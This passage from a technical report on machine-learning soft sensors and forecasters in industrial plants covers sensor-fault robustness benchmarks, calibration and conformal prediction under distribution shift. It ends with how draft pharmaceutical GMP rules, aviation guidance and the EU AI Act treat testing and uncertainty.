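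### The same data, another model

Fault-test results can change when developers retrain a model. The researchers repeated the whole training and selection procedure with three random seeds. On the Beijing data, PatchTST's clean error hardly changed (0.338, 0.333 and 0.330), but its worst-scenario ratio was 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35. The second version was extremely sensitive to spikes. Among 14 candidate settings that had performed almost equally well in validation, four had this weakness, all with a larger network and a high learning rate. The clean results showed no sign of it, so a penicillin plant that retrains its soft sensor every spring would have to repeat the fault tests each time.

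The most harmful fault also depends on what the model predicts. On the transformer data, when the models forecast all seven quantities six hours ahead, the worst-scenario ratios ranged from 1.2 to 1.6, and for most models the worst fault was missing data or a stuck sensor. When they forecast only the oil temperature from the same inputs, the ratios rose to between 5.6 and 7.5, and the worst faults were noise and attenuation. So a plant can't apply one model's fault tests to another model that uses the same sensors.

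The table shows the average change in the worst-scenario ratio for each of five training methods meant to make models more robust, with the range over the three seeds. Negative values are improvements.

| Method | Beijing air | Wind turbine | Transformer | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | −0.34 to −0.14 | −0.10 to −0.03 | About 0 | +0.01 to +0.02 |
| Randomised training | −0.37 to −0.15 | −0.06 to −0.03 | About 0 | 0.00 to +0.01 |
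| Training on other faults | −0.22 to +0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | About 0 | −0.04 to −0.01 |
| Averaging several models | −0.42 to +0.09 | −0.06 to −0.02 | −0.01 to 0.00 | −0.02 |
| RevIN | +0.04 to +0.10 | +0.04 to +0.14 | +0.12 to +0.13 | +0.27 to +0.29 |

Adversarial training trains the model on small input changes chosen to raise its error most. Randomised training uses random changes instead. Both helped where noise and other false values were the main problem. On the Beijing data, randomised training raised the error on clean inputs by 0.02 to 0.03. The largest improvements in that column come partly from the one unusually fragile version of PatchTST.

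Training on faults helped consistently only on the traffic data. The seven kinds of fault used in training differed from the eight in the test, which is fairer than using the same faults for both because operators can't know exactly how a plant's sensors will fail.

RevIN rescales each sensor's readings by their average and spread within the window. It reduced the clean error on the transformer and traffic data but increased the worst-scenario ratio on every dataset. A plausible reason is that an offset or a stuck value distorts the average and spread, and therefore every rescaled reading in the window. A developer who compared only clean errors would have counted RevIN as an improvement on those two datasets.

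### Simulated faults and real ones

These results come from real sensor data with artificial faults. The benchmark's developers write that low degradation supports robustness "only within the evaluated scenarios". They want engineers to check a model against recorded faults from the intended system before using it, and they propose field studies that compare how models rank under artificial and recorded faults.

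Few studies have tested this yet. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) compares anomaly detectors on a simulated process and a real plant. It uses the same method to construct disturbances that an attacker might cause in each, and holds the detectors to a fixed false-alarm rate. The detection rates from the simulator did not hold in the plant, where neural detectors had the lowest rates. But the detectors ranked in a similar, though not identical, order on both.

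A plant could use such a simulator to drop the weakest candidates, but not to promise its operators a particular detection rate. Even this conclusion rests on only two processes, both almost always in a steady state, unlike a penicillin batch, which never is. The disturbances on the real plant were also artificial, so the study can't show how well the detectors would find natural faults.

*DataTrace* (2026) does compare artificial with natural faults, but in data-processing software instead of a plant. Language-model agents had to find the cause of an error in a data pipeline. The researchers compared 258 runs on injected faults with 60 runs on ten real incidents. They measured the difference between the two sets of faults with the total-variation distance:

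*TV* = ½ Σ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|

Here *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the shares of fault type *i* among the injected and the real faults. The distance was 1.0, the maximum, so the two sets had no fault type in common. Almost all the real incidents were logic errors that caused no error message. Even so, the three language models ranked in the same order on both sets. This is weak evidence that rankings transfer from injected to real faults, because two random orderings of three models agree one time in six.

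Both studies suggest that rankings carry over from simulation to reality better than error rates do. Whether this also holds for sensor faults in a soft sensor or a forecasting model is still a guess.

A plant with a soft sensor could test whether simulated faults predict real errors, because the laboratory provides true values even while a probe is failing. After a recorded fault, engineers would estimate its size, add the same fault to undisturbed batches and compare the simulated increase in error with the real one. If the simulation predicted an extra 0.5 g/L and the real fault added 0.9 g/L, the simulated fault probably left something out. FactoryNet similarly paired 1,155 real and simulated robot episodes and measured the gap in each phase of the movement. One penicillin plant would need decades to collect enough faults, so several plants would have to pool their records.

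### Combined faults and feedback

All eight scenarios in SensorFault-Bench test one type of fault at a time, but real faults can occur together. SensorFault-Bench cites a case in which a low battery on a buoy disturbed every temperature sensor on board.

The effect of two faults on squared error isn't the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a drifting pH probe makes the penicillin estimate 1 g/L too high, and a faulty off-gas reading does the same. Each fault alone adds 1 to the squared error of an otherwise perfect estimate, but together they make the estimate 2 g/L too high and add 4. If one fault raises the estimate and the other lowers it by the same amount, they cancel out and add nothing. This happens even in a linear model. In a neural network, the second fault may also remove the reading that had compensated for the first.

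Engineers can't test every pair of faults, but they could concentrate on sensors that share a cause of failure, such as a power supply, a data link or a technician who calibrates them all on the same day.

Feedback is harder to test with recorded data. The benchmark changes the readings but leaves the future values as they were, which is correct as long as nobody acts on the forecast. Now consider the controller in IndPenSim that sets the feed of phenylacetic acid from a soft sensor's estimates. If the estimate is too high by *b*, the controller reduces the feed until the estimate equals the target *r*. The true concentration is then

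*y* = *r* − *b*

The display shows the right value while the fungus gets too little of the acid. Adding a fault to the records of an old batch can show that the estimate is wrong by *b*, but not how much penicillin the plant loses. To estimate that loss, engineers need a simulator that calculates how the process responds. SensorFault-Bench excludes scenarios in which the process responds to the fault because they would require a separate simulator for every system.

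### How often faults occur

A worst-scenario score ignores how common the fault is. On the traffic data, ModernTCN has a slightly lower error than PatchTST when data are missing (0.728 against 0.759), but PatchTST is clearly better without faults (0.453 against 0.575). If *q* is the share of time with missing data, the average errors are

PatchTST: 0.453 + 0.306*q*
ModernTCN: 0.575 + 0.153*q*

ModernTCN is more accurate on average only if data are missing more than 80% of the time (*q* > 0.8). Someone who chose it for its lower error under faults would have a less accurate model on almost any realistic road.

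Fault severity matters in the same way. SensorFault-Bench treats all severities as equally likely. When it instead gave more weight to mild faults, PatchTST also had the lowest error in the worst scenario on the traffic data. The lead changed on the wind turbine data too, though only by about 0.001.

A plant that wants a low average error can reasonably weight each scenario by its frequency. It can get the frequencies of common faults from maintenance records, but the frequencies of rare faults remain uncertain. For example, a year of 26 batches without a stuck probe is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%. Where a single failure could hurt someone or destroy a batch, the average is the wrong measure, and the plant should set a separate limit for each scenario.

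### Proof instead of tests

However many scenarios engineers test, the model could still fail at a severity between two tests or under a disturbance nobody simulated. Formal verification tries to close this gap by proving a statement about every input in a region. ISO/IEC 24029-2, the second part of the standards series on the robustness of neural networks, covers these methods. A typical statement is

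|*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ *δ* for every *x*′ whose readings each differ from those in *x* by at most *ε*

In words, if no reading changes by more than *ε*, the estimate changes by no more than *δ*. Adversarial tests search the region for the input that changes the estimate most. If they find one that changes it by more than *δ*, the model has failed, but if they don't, such an input may still exist.

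The fragile version of PatchTST is a good argument for these methods. It looked normal on clean data, and tests from a fault catalogue without spikes would have missed its weakness. A worst-case search doesn't require anyone to think of the right fault in advance. It is also the appropriate test if the plant must expect deliberate manipulation of its data.

*Quantifying Robustness* gives the reply that such perturbations rarely occur naturally, and that unrealistic assumptions limit the relevance of both approaches to industry. A linear soft sensor shows the difficulty. The largest possible change in its estimate is

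*δ* = *ε* × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|)

where the *w* are the model's weights. The penicillin soft sensor has 2,760 input values. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.01 g/L per standard deviation, so their sizes add up to 27.6. For *ε* = 0.01 SD, the estimate can change by at most 0.28 g/L. This is a useful guarantee, but it covers only tiny disturbances. For *ε* = 0.75 SD, the strongest drift in SensorFault-Bench, the limit is 20.7 g/L, which is useless to an operator. It assumes that all 2,760 values are wrong at once, each in the most harmful direction.

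For neural networks, the limits are often looser still. A common method passes a range of possible values through the network layer by layer without tracking how the values depend on each other. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, for example, *x* − *x* is always 0, but subtracting the ranges gives −1 to 1. Such overestimates can build up over many layers or time steps. Exact methods avoid them but may take far too long for a large network.

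The reply is less convincing when the proof covers a realistic fault. If only the pH probe is wrong, 120 of the 2,760 values can change. Their weights add up to 1.2, so an error of up to 0.75 SD moves the estimate by at most 0.9 g/L. Engineers can check every drift in that range with one calculation, whereas a test would try only a few sizes. Adversarial training also made models less sensitive to ordinary noise and offsets on two of the four datasets, which is a reason not to dismiss worst-case methods altogether.

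A successful proof shows only that the fault won't move the estimate far from what it would otherwise have been. If a new fungus strain was already making the soft sensor read 3 g/L too high, the reading may stay 3 g/L too high. For a neural network, the proof usually holds only around the recorded windows the engineers chose, so it may not cover next year's batches. Somebody also has to decide how far a real pH probe can drift, which the plant can learn only from its calibration records.

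## Does calibrated uncertainty last when conditions change?

No scenario catalogue or proof covers everything that can happen in a plant, so operators need to know how much they can trust each estimate. A model can show this by giving a wider interval or a lower probability when it is likely to be wrong. Engineers can match these intervals and probabilities to past data fairly easily, but keeping them accurate after a change of strain, probe or control mode is much harder. The methods that come closest to doing so need a steady supply of true values.

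### Probabilities and frequencies

A classifier is calibrated if events it gives a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. To check this, engineers group the predictions by stated probability and compare each group's average with the observed frequency. A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against average predicted probability, and a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. In this invented example, a model predicts which of 1,000 pumps will fail within a month.

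| Stated probability | Pumps | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 4% |
| 30% | 150 | 40% |
| 80% | 50 | 60% |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × |*f*ₖ − *p*ₖ|

Here *n*ₖ is the number of pumps in group *k*, *N* the total, *f*ₖ the share that failed and *p*ₖ the stated probability. The result is only 0.033, even though the model overstates the risk by 20 percentage points for the pumps that a maintenance team would look at first.

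A low ECE also doesn't make a model useful. In total 122 pumps failed, so a model that gave every pump a probability of 12.2% would have an ECE of zero without helping the team decide which to repair. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, point out this weakness and also report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

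Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

The value of *y*ᵢ is 1 if the pump failed and 0 otherwise. The first model has a Brier score of 0.082, and the constant model has a score of 0.107. Lower scores are better, so the model that distinguishes between pumps ranks higher.

### Coverage and width of intervals

Prediction intervals can also be calibrated but uninformative. Suppose 5% of all the penicillin values a plant has ever recorded are below 1 g/L and 5% are above 30 g/L. The interval from 1 to 30 g/L is then perfectly calibrated at 90%, but it is the same on the first day as at harvest, so it can't help anyone decide when to stop a batch.

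The interval score combines width and misses in one number. For an interval from *l* to *u* that should contain the true value with probability 1 − *α*, it is

*S* = (*u* − *l*) + (2/*α*) × (distance of the true value outside the interval)

At 90%, each g/L outside the interval costs as much as 20 g/L of extra width. The interval from 1 to 30 g/L scores at least 29. A soft sensor whose intervals are 4.1 g/L wide and miss 16% of the values, by 0.5 g/L on average, scores 4.1 + 20 × 0.16 × 0.5 = 5.7. It is much more useful despite its poor coverage. The weighted interval score extends this to *K* intervals at different levels and the median forecast *m*:

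WIS = (½|*y* − *m*| + Σ (*α*ₖ/2) *S*ₖ) / (*K* + ½)

Windmann and colleagues recommend this score or a similar one alongside coverage and average width. For classifiers, they recommend the ECE, a reliability diagram and a score such as the Brier score.

A coverage figure also needs a margin of error. Suppose 168 of 200 laboratory values fall inside the soft sensor's 90% intervals, so coverage is 84%. If the 200 values were independent and the true coverage were 90%, the standard error would be √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or 2.1 percentage points. The 6-point shortfall would then be about 2.8 standard errors, which is unlikely to occur by chance.

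But values from the same batch aren't independent, so misses tend to come together. If *ρ* is the correlation between misses in the same batch and *b* the number of samples per batch (here 19), the effective number of points is

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*b* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of only 0.22 between samples from the same batch, 200 samples carry about as much information as 40 independent ones. The standard error is then 4.7 percentage points, so the shortfall is only about 1.3 standard errors and could easily be chance. The plant would need more batches to tell, because more samples from the same batches would help very little.

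### What happened to classifiers in 2019

Ovadia and colleagues tested how well neural networks stay calibrated under distribution shift. They trained image classifiers on two public datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and distorted the test images in 16 ways at five strengths. They also trained a model to predict ad clicks on a dataset from the advertising company Criteo, then replaced growing shares of the categorical inputs with random values.

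They compared several ways of producing probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a constant chosen so that the probabilities fit a validation set. Dropout switches off random parts of the network in repeated runs and averages the results. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. Each cell gives the median ECE over the shifted versions of the data, followed by the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions reached or exceeded.

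| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Criteo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted network | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Dropout | **0.034** / 0.174 | 0.043 / 0.109 | **0.085** / **0.116** |
| Ensemble | 0.037 / **0.110** | **0.032** / **0.053** | 0.100 / 0.141 |

Temperature scaling gave well-calibrated probabilities on undistorted images, but their calibration worsened as distortion increased. On the Criteo data, a table of numbers and categories, it did worse than no adjustment. Calibration on a validation set therefore didn't guarantee calibration under shift. Ensembles stayed best calibrated on the photographs, which led many engineers to prefer them. But on the Criteo data, which resemble a plant's records more closely than photographs do, the ensemble's expected calibration error was no better than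 the unadjusted network's.

### Foundation models, on average and in detail

Recent studies of time-series foundation models seem to disagree about how well calibrated they are. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models without further training on six datasets, including glucose readings, product reviews and crime reports. It measured probabilistic calibration error (PCE), the average gap between the stated probability of a predicted quantile and the share of outcomes that fell below it, taken over nine quantiles from 10% to 90%. The models mostly had a PCE of about 0.05 or less, better than a classical method and an older neural network. Their prediction intervals showed no general tendency to be too narrow or too wide.

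With an error of 0.05, an 80% interval can contain only 70% of the outcomes, because the 10% and 90% quantiles can both be 5 points too close to the middle. Adler and colleagues also found that models became overconfident when they built long forecasts by feeding their own predictions back in as data. When one such method used short steps, its intervals often contained over 15 percentage points fewer outcomes than they should have.

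*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports less favourable results. It tests 14 models on 55 configurations of the GIFT-Eval benchmark and calculates calibration error in three ways. The pooled error combines all forecast steps. The per-step error averages separate measurements for each step, so intervals that are too wide for the next hour can't offset intervals that are too narrow for tomorrow. The third version also separates high predictions from low ones. The last column shows how much the pooled error changed after recalibration on the earliest 20% of each series' forecast windows, for the 42 configurations with enough data.

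| Model | Pooled | Per step | Per step and predicted value | Pooled error after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | **0.048** | **0.078** | 0.123 | −12% |
| TiRex | 0.050 | 0.080 | **0.116** | −16% |
| Chronos-2 | 0.064 | 0.092 | 0.123 | −40% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.074 | 0.101 | 0.125 | −51% |
| Sundial | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.196 | −58% |

The pooled errors of the better models are close to those Adler and colleagues found, so the two studies differ more in level of detail than in results. *From Tables to Time* (2025) found similar pooled values on 81 GIFT-Eval tasks, 0.048 for TiRex and 0.136 for Sundial. Sundial is a clear exception, since its 80% intervals contain only 40% of outcomes.

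The finer measures reveal errors that matter for decisions. When Moirai-Small, a smaller version of Moirai-Large, predicted peaks in air pollution, 27% of the outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. The average hid this because the model erred in the opposite direction when pollution was low. The last measure is harder to estimate, and part of the rise from the second column to the third is noise. For Chronos-2, only about a third of that rise remains after correcting for the noise.

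Pooled figures in developers' own reports need the same caution. According to its developers (2026), the forecasting model *t₀* produces intervals that contain only about 2 percentage points fewer outcomes than they should. The developers also warn that intervals can have the right coverage even when both ends are too high or both are too low. An operator who cares only about estimates that are too high should therefore check the relevant end separately.

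Recalibration gives the most direct evidence on whether calibration lasts. The method learns which predicted quantile had, say, 90% of past outcomes below it, and uses that quantile from then on. On average, it reduced the pooled error by 37% when the calibration windows came from the past, but by 67% when the researchers drew them at random from the whole period. The random draw includes windows from the same period as the test windows, sometimes right next to them, which a plant won't have when it uses the model. Recalibration on past windows reduced the error per step in only 62% of the model-dataset pairs.

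A single correction for all forecast steps can't fix errors that run in opposite directions at different steps. Suppose 95% of outcomes fall below the predicted 90% quantile one hour ahead, but only 85% do two days ahead. With equal numbers of forecasts at each step, the pooled share is exactly 90%. The correction would move both shares in the same direction, so it could improve one only by making the other worse.

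Neither study shows how intervals behave in a factory. Adler and colleagues used no industrial data and left distribution shift for later work. GIFT-Eval has energy data but none from manufacturing. IND-Eval has industrial data, but its nCRPS scores mix calibration with accuracy, so they can't show how often the true value fell inside an interval.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any model's output into intervals with a guaranteed coverage, under one main assumption. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most common version, split conformal prediction. For the penicillin soft sensor, it works like this:

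1. Set aside *n* laboratory values that the developers haven't used for training.
2. Calculate the soft sensor's absolute error for each one.
3. Sort the errors and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. Call it *q*.
4. For each new estimate *ŷ*, give the interval from *ŷ* − *q* to *ŷ* + *q*.

With 99 values and a target of 90%, *q* is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 1.8 g/L, the interval for an estimate of 23 g/L is 21.2 to 24.8 g/L. A 90% interval needs at least nine values, because with fewer the required rank would exceed the number of errors.

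The guarantee is

1 − *α* ≤ P(the interval contains the true value) ≤ 1 − *α* + 1/(*n* + 1)

The upper limit also requires that no two errors are equal. The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 99 old errors and the new one is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% probability of being among the 90 smallest. This holds however inaccurate the soft sensor is, but an inaccurate one gets wide intervals.

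Using the same *q* for every estimate is crude, because errors are probably smaller early in a batch, when there is little penicillin. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a better version for models that predict quantiles. It shifts both ends of the model's own interval outwards or inwards by a constant, so the interval can still be narrow on day two and wide on day nine. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) explains that a plant can keep more of its records for calibration if it uses a foundation model without training it. Calibration may also be necessary for such models, because those compared in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) predict only the quantiles from 10% to 90%, which give an 80% interval but not a 90% one.

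Data collected over time may not be exchangeable. If a reattached probe makes every later error larger, a new error is more likely to rank near the top among the earlier ones. Suppose the errors are normally distributed around zero and 90% of them have an absolute value below 1.8 g/L. An offset of 1 g/L would reduce coverage from 90% to about 76%, while the intervals stayed the same width.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, reduce the loss by giving recent errors more weight when they calculate *q*. This weighting makes the effective sample smaller. If each error gets 5% less weight than the one after it, even a long record is equivalent to only about 39 equally weighted values, or two penicillin batches.

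### Intervals that adapt

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the intervals after each true value instead of assuming exchangeability. Let *α* be the target share of misses, here 0.1, and *α*ₜ the setting for the interval at time *t*. After each laboratory result, the method updates the setting:

*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *γ*(*α* − errₜ)

If the true value was outside the interval, errₜ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. A miss lowers the setting and makes the next interval wider, while a hit makes it slightly narrower. The step size *γ* controls the speed. Over *T* results, the share of misses differs from the target by at most

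(max(*α*₁, 1 − *α*₁) + *γ*) / (*Tγ*)

The bound needs no assumption about how the data change. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks and show four for which intervals with a fixed setting clearly failed. Over windows of 500 trading days, the adaptive intervals' coverage varied around 90% by about as much as chance alone would produce.

A penicillin plant takes a year to collect 500 laboratory values. With *γ* = 0.005, the step size that Gibbs and Candès used, the bound after 494 values is 0.37, so the guarantee allows a miss rate of up to 47%. Bringing the bound down to 2 percentage points would take 18 years. The method will normally do better than this worst case, but the guarantee itself is of little use to the plant. With *γ* = 0.05, the bound would reach 2 percentage points in about two years. But three misses in a row would then push *α*ₜ from 0.1 to below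 zero, where the method gives an infinitely wide interval. It would take about seven hits, or three and a half days, to return to a finite one.

*Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes the same dilemma and lists four later methods that address it, mostly by choosing or combining step sizes automatically. All four need the true values. The circuit-board plant doesn't learn whether the boards it released were defective, so it couldn't calculate errₜ for those boards.

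### A good average with a bad mode

The intervals may fail in one operating mode even if their long-run coverage is exactly right. In this invented year, four in five laboratory values come from recipe batches.

| Control mode | Laboratory values | Outside the interval | Interval coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 400 | 10 | 97.5% |
| Operator | 100 | 40 | 60% |
| Both | 500 | 50 | 90% |

Adaptive conformal inference might never correct this. With *γ* = 0.005, an operator-controlled batch of 19 values would lower *α*ₜ from 0.10 to about 0.07, and the next four recipe batches would bring it back to 0.10. The intervals would be slightly too wide for most of the year and far too narrow whenever an operator controls the feeds.

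*Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) shows that a method can have correct average coverage and still be useless. A method could give an interval containing every possible value nine times out of ten and an empty interval the tenth time, which would achieve 90% coverage but give operators no information. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) addresses the related criticism that adaptive methods merely make up for their last mistakes. It groups predictions by the current value of *α*ₜ and reports coverage close to 90% in most groups. This is some evidence against that criticism, but it doesn't show that coverage is close to 90% within each control mode.

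Bastani and colleagues' own method tracks coverage in each group the user names and brings every group towards the target. The groups may overlap, as operator-controlled batches and batches with a new nutrient supplier might. The method can't make up for the shortage of data in rare groups. For a group with *n* values, the remaining error is on the order of 1/√*n*, which is about 10 percentage points for the 95 values from five operator-controlled batches. The user also has to know in advance that the control mode matters.

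### Uncertainty wrappers

Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) developed the uncertainty wrapper, a layer around an existing model that estimates how likely each output is to be wrong. They distinguish three sources of uncertainty. The model may fit imperfectly even under good conditions, its inputs may be poor in quality, or someone may use it outside its intended scope.

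The wrapper handles the first two with a decision tree. The tree groups past cases by factors such as how long ago the pH probe was calibrated or how many readings are missing, and the wrapper then calculates an upper limit for the error rate in each group. Suppose the soft sensor made no serious error in 59 cases with a freshly calibrated probe. With 95% confidence, the error rate in that group is at most 5%. If there were only 10 cases with an old calibration, also without a serious error, the limit would be 26% because there is less data.

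A separate part estimates the probability *s* that the soft sensor is outside its scope, for example because the vessel runs at an unfamiliar temperature. If *e* is the limit for the error rate inside the scope, and the wrapper counts every estimate outside it as wrong, the total uncertainty is

*u* = 1 − (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*)

With *e* = 5% and *s* = 2%, *u* is 6.9%. Keeping the parts separate helps operators respond, since a technician can recalibrate a probe, but a new strain needs new training data. The limits in the tree still rely on past cases, so they can be wrong if something changes that neither the tree nor the scope check takes into account.

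### ODD conditions in a Bayesian network

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) combines the model's own uncertainty with the conditions in the ODD. Its example is a self-parking car that has to detect pedestrians. The method starts from a hazard, such as a collision, and uses a fault tree to map the events that could lead to it. It then links these events to measurable conditions such as fog, light and speed.

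They then convert the tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which a table gives each variable's probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. Experts fill in the first tables, and data from operation can refine them. Another variable represents the detector's own uncertainty, which they estimate from the spread of its outputs over repeated runs with dropout. While the car drives, its sensors supply the current conditions *c*, and the network calculates the probability of safe behaviour *q*:

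P(*q* | *c*) = P(*q*, *c*) / P(*c*)

The penicillin plant could use a much smaller network. This table gives invented probabilities that the estimate is within 1 g/L of the true value.

| Control mode | Small spread between runs | Large spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 95% | 80% |
| Operator | 70% | 40% |

If the spread is small and an operator controls the feeds, the network gives 70%. The spread alone would have suggested much more confidence, because the repeated runs use the same training data and can agree on a wrong answer. If the control system doesn't report the mode, the network averages over both modes. If 80% of batches follow the recipe, and that share is the same among batches with a small spread, the result is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%.

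This is a sensible way to use knowledge about conditions that the plant has rarely recorded. But if an expert entered 70% and the real figure is 50%, the network's predictions will be overconfident under operator control. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance offer their software as a proof of concept, so a plant should compare the network's probabilities with laboratory values, as it would for any other model.

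### Accept, measure or hand over

The operators can accept an estimate, send a sample to the laboratory or stop using the soft sensor for a while. The best choice depends on what a mistake costs. In the simulated plant, a vessel yields about 9.5 kg of penicillin per hour, so waiting four hours for a laboratory result costs at most 38 kg. Suppose that harvesting a batch below the minimum yield means discarding 1,900 kg. If *p* is the probability of this, accepting the estimate is cheaper on average as long as

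*p* × 1,900 kg < 38 kg

The threshold is therefore 2%. To see what other thresholds would cost, imagine 100 harvest decisions. The soft sensor gives a risk of 0.5% for 60 of them, 3% for 25 and 10% for 15. The last column assumes that the process has changed and that all the real risks are four times the sensor's estimates.

| Rule | Samples | Expected loss if calibrated | Expected loss after the change |
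|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 0 | 4,845 kg | 19,380 kg |
| Measure if the stated risk is above 5% | 15 | 2,565 kg | 8,550 kg |
| Measure if the stated risk is above 2% | 40 | 2,090 kg | 3,800 kg |
| Always measure | 100 | 3,800 kg | 3,800 kg |

With calibrated risks, the 2% threshold saves 1,710 kg compared with measuring every time. After the change, this saving disappears, and the 5% threshold leads to more than twice the loss of always measuring. A plant that doubts its soft sensor's calibration should therefore set the threshold low, at least until it has checked the stated risks on later batches.

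A rule for when a model should abstain can fail on real production data. Pfab and Rothering's circuit-board models leave doubtful boards to a person, but on later data they released far more defective boards than the 1% limit allowed.

A laboratory result settles only one decision. If the cause of the uncertainty persists, for example because the plant has switched to a new strain, the operators would need a new sample each time. Suppose that running the rest of the batch without the soft sensor loses 150 kg because the harvest is less well timed. Handing over at once then loses less if the operators would otherwise need four or more extra samples. When confidence is low, the system should therefore display a warning with the likely cause, and the EU's draft rules for AI in medicine production also suggest considering an "undecided" result. The plant must also keep enough laboratory capacity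 and trained operators for days when many estimates fail the threshold at once, as they probably will after a change that affects every vessel.

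## What rules require and what they leave open

A plant that makes medicines can't settle all of this internally, because inspectors judge how it controls its production. PIC/S's *Annex 22* is a draft annex on AI to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). Inspectors working together at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international network of medicines inspectorates. EASA's 2024 concept paper, *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, covers aviation. The EU's AI Act is a law that applies across industries. The table compares the three texts.

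| | Draft Annex 22 (PIC/S) | Concept paper (EASA) | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on later data | Optional, as one way to keep test data independent | Not in DM-08, the objective on test data | No, but testing data must allow an "independent evaluation" |
| ODD coverage | Yes: test data for "the full sample space" and all subgroups | Yes: "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set" | In part: data must be "sufficiently representative" |
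| Scenarios | In part: "all common and rare variations", but no fault catalogue | Robustness is one of the challenges it covers | In part: "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults |
| Calibration | In part: confidence scores and a threshold, but no check of the scores | Uncertainty is one of the challenges it covers | No, but the instructions must state the accuracy |
| Pass mark | The plant sets it, at least as high as the performance of the old process | The "necessary level" of completeness, without a number | The provider sets thresholds before the test |
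| Legal force | None yet, and a guideline once final | Guidance | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 |

None of the three explicitly requires a test on later data. The draft annex allows a plant to collect test data after training ends, which amounts to a temporal split, or to take them from an existing pool before training starts. A random split could therefore satisfy the rule on independence. The circuit-board models passed such a test and then missed far too many defects on later data. An inspector could still object to a random split, because the annex also calls for good performance on new data from the intended use.

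Legal force matters as much as wording. A medicine maker's binding duties come from EU legislation, and the GMP guidelines help interpret them (IntuitionLabs, 2026). But guidelines can become law. Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers* reports that directly applicable regulations have governed GMP for veterinary medicines since 16 July 2026, and that they use "shall" where the earlier guidance used "should".

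### Which models the draft annex covers

The draft annex applies to critical uses, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Whether it covers the penicillin soft sensor depends on how the plant uses the sensor. If operators only use it to decide when to harvest, a wrong estimate mainly reduces yield. If the plant also uses it to judge whether a batch meets its quality limits, the annex applies.

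For critical uses, the model must stay fixed after training and always give the same output for the same input. A trained LSTM can meet both conditions, even if it predicts intervals, if it gives the same interval for the same input. A model that estimates its uncertainty from repeated runs with dropout would need to use the same random numbers each time.

Adaptive conformal inference is harder to classify because it changes the width of the intervals after each laboratory result. An inspector might therefore regard it as a model that keeps learning in use. The draft would then exclude one of the few methods that can restore interval coverage to its target after a process changes.

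### Sample space and subgroups

Before the acceptance test, a process expert has to describe the input data the model should handle, including rare variations and possible errors. The draft calls this the input sample space. It is similar to an ODD, but it can miss conditions that don't show up in the readings, such as a new fungus strain.

The plant should also divide the sample space into subgroups where this is relevant, such as by site, equipment, material or type of defect. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* describes a model used by a client of the consultant Sachin Bhandari to rate the risk of deviations, which are departures from the plant's procedures. The model was trained on data from a site that made sterile products. At a packaging site, words from the model's training data, such as "sterile", were missing, so it rated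 every deviation low or medium, including some that were high-risk. The quality team approved each rating because each looked reasonable. Only a review that compared several months of ratings by site revealed the problem. A test with the packaging site as a subgroup could have revealed it before anyone used the model there.

The draft requires enough test data in every subgroup for "adequate statistical confidence", but doesn't define that phrase. In the harvest example, the pass mark was 59 batches without a serious over-reading. If the penicillin plant applied that mark to each combination of two control modes and two nutrient suppliers, it would need 236 batches, or about nine years of production.

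The draft advises against generating test data, which would be the obvious way to fill the gaps, and requires a full justification from anyone who does. Its example is generative AI, but on a strict reading the clause also covers adding a pH drift to the record of a real batch. Plants would then have to test rare variations without the usual means of producing them. The final text could avoid this by treating a documented change to a real record differently from wholly synthetic data.

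### Who may see the test data

If a plant takes its test data from an existing pool, the developers should never have had access to the test data. The data should stay in one protected place, with no copies elsewhere and a log of who opens or changes them. The plant should also record which data it used for testing, when, and how many times.

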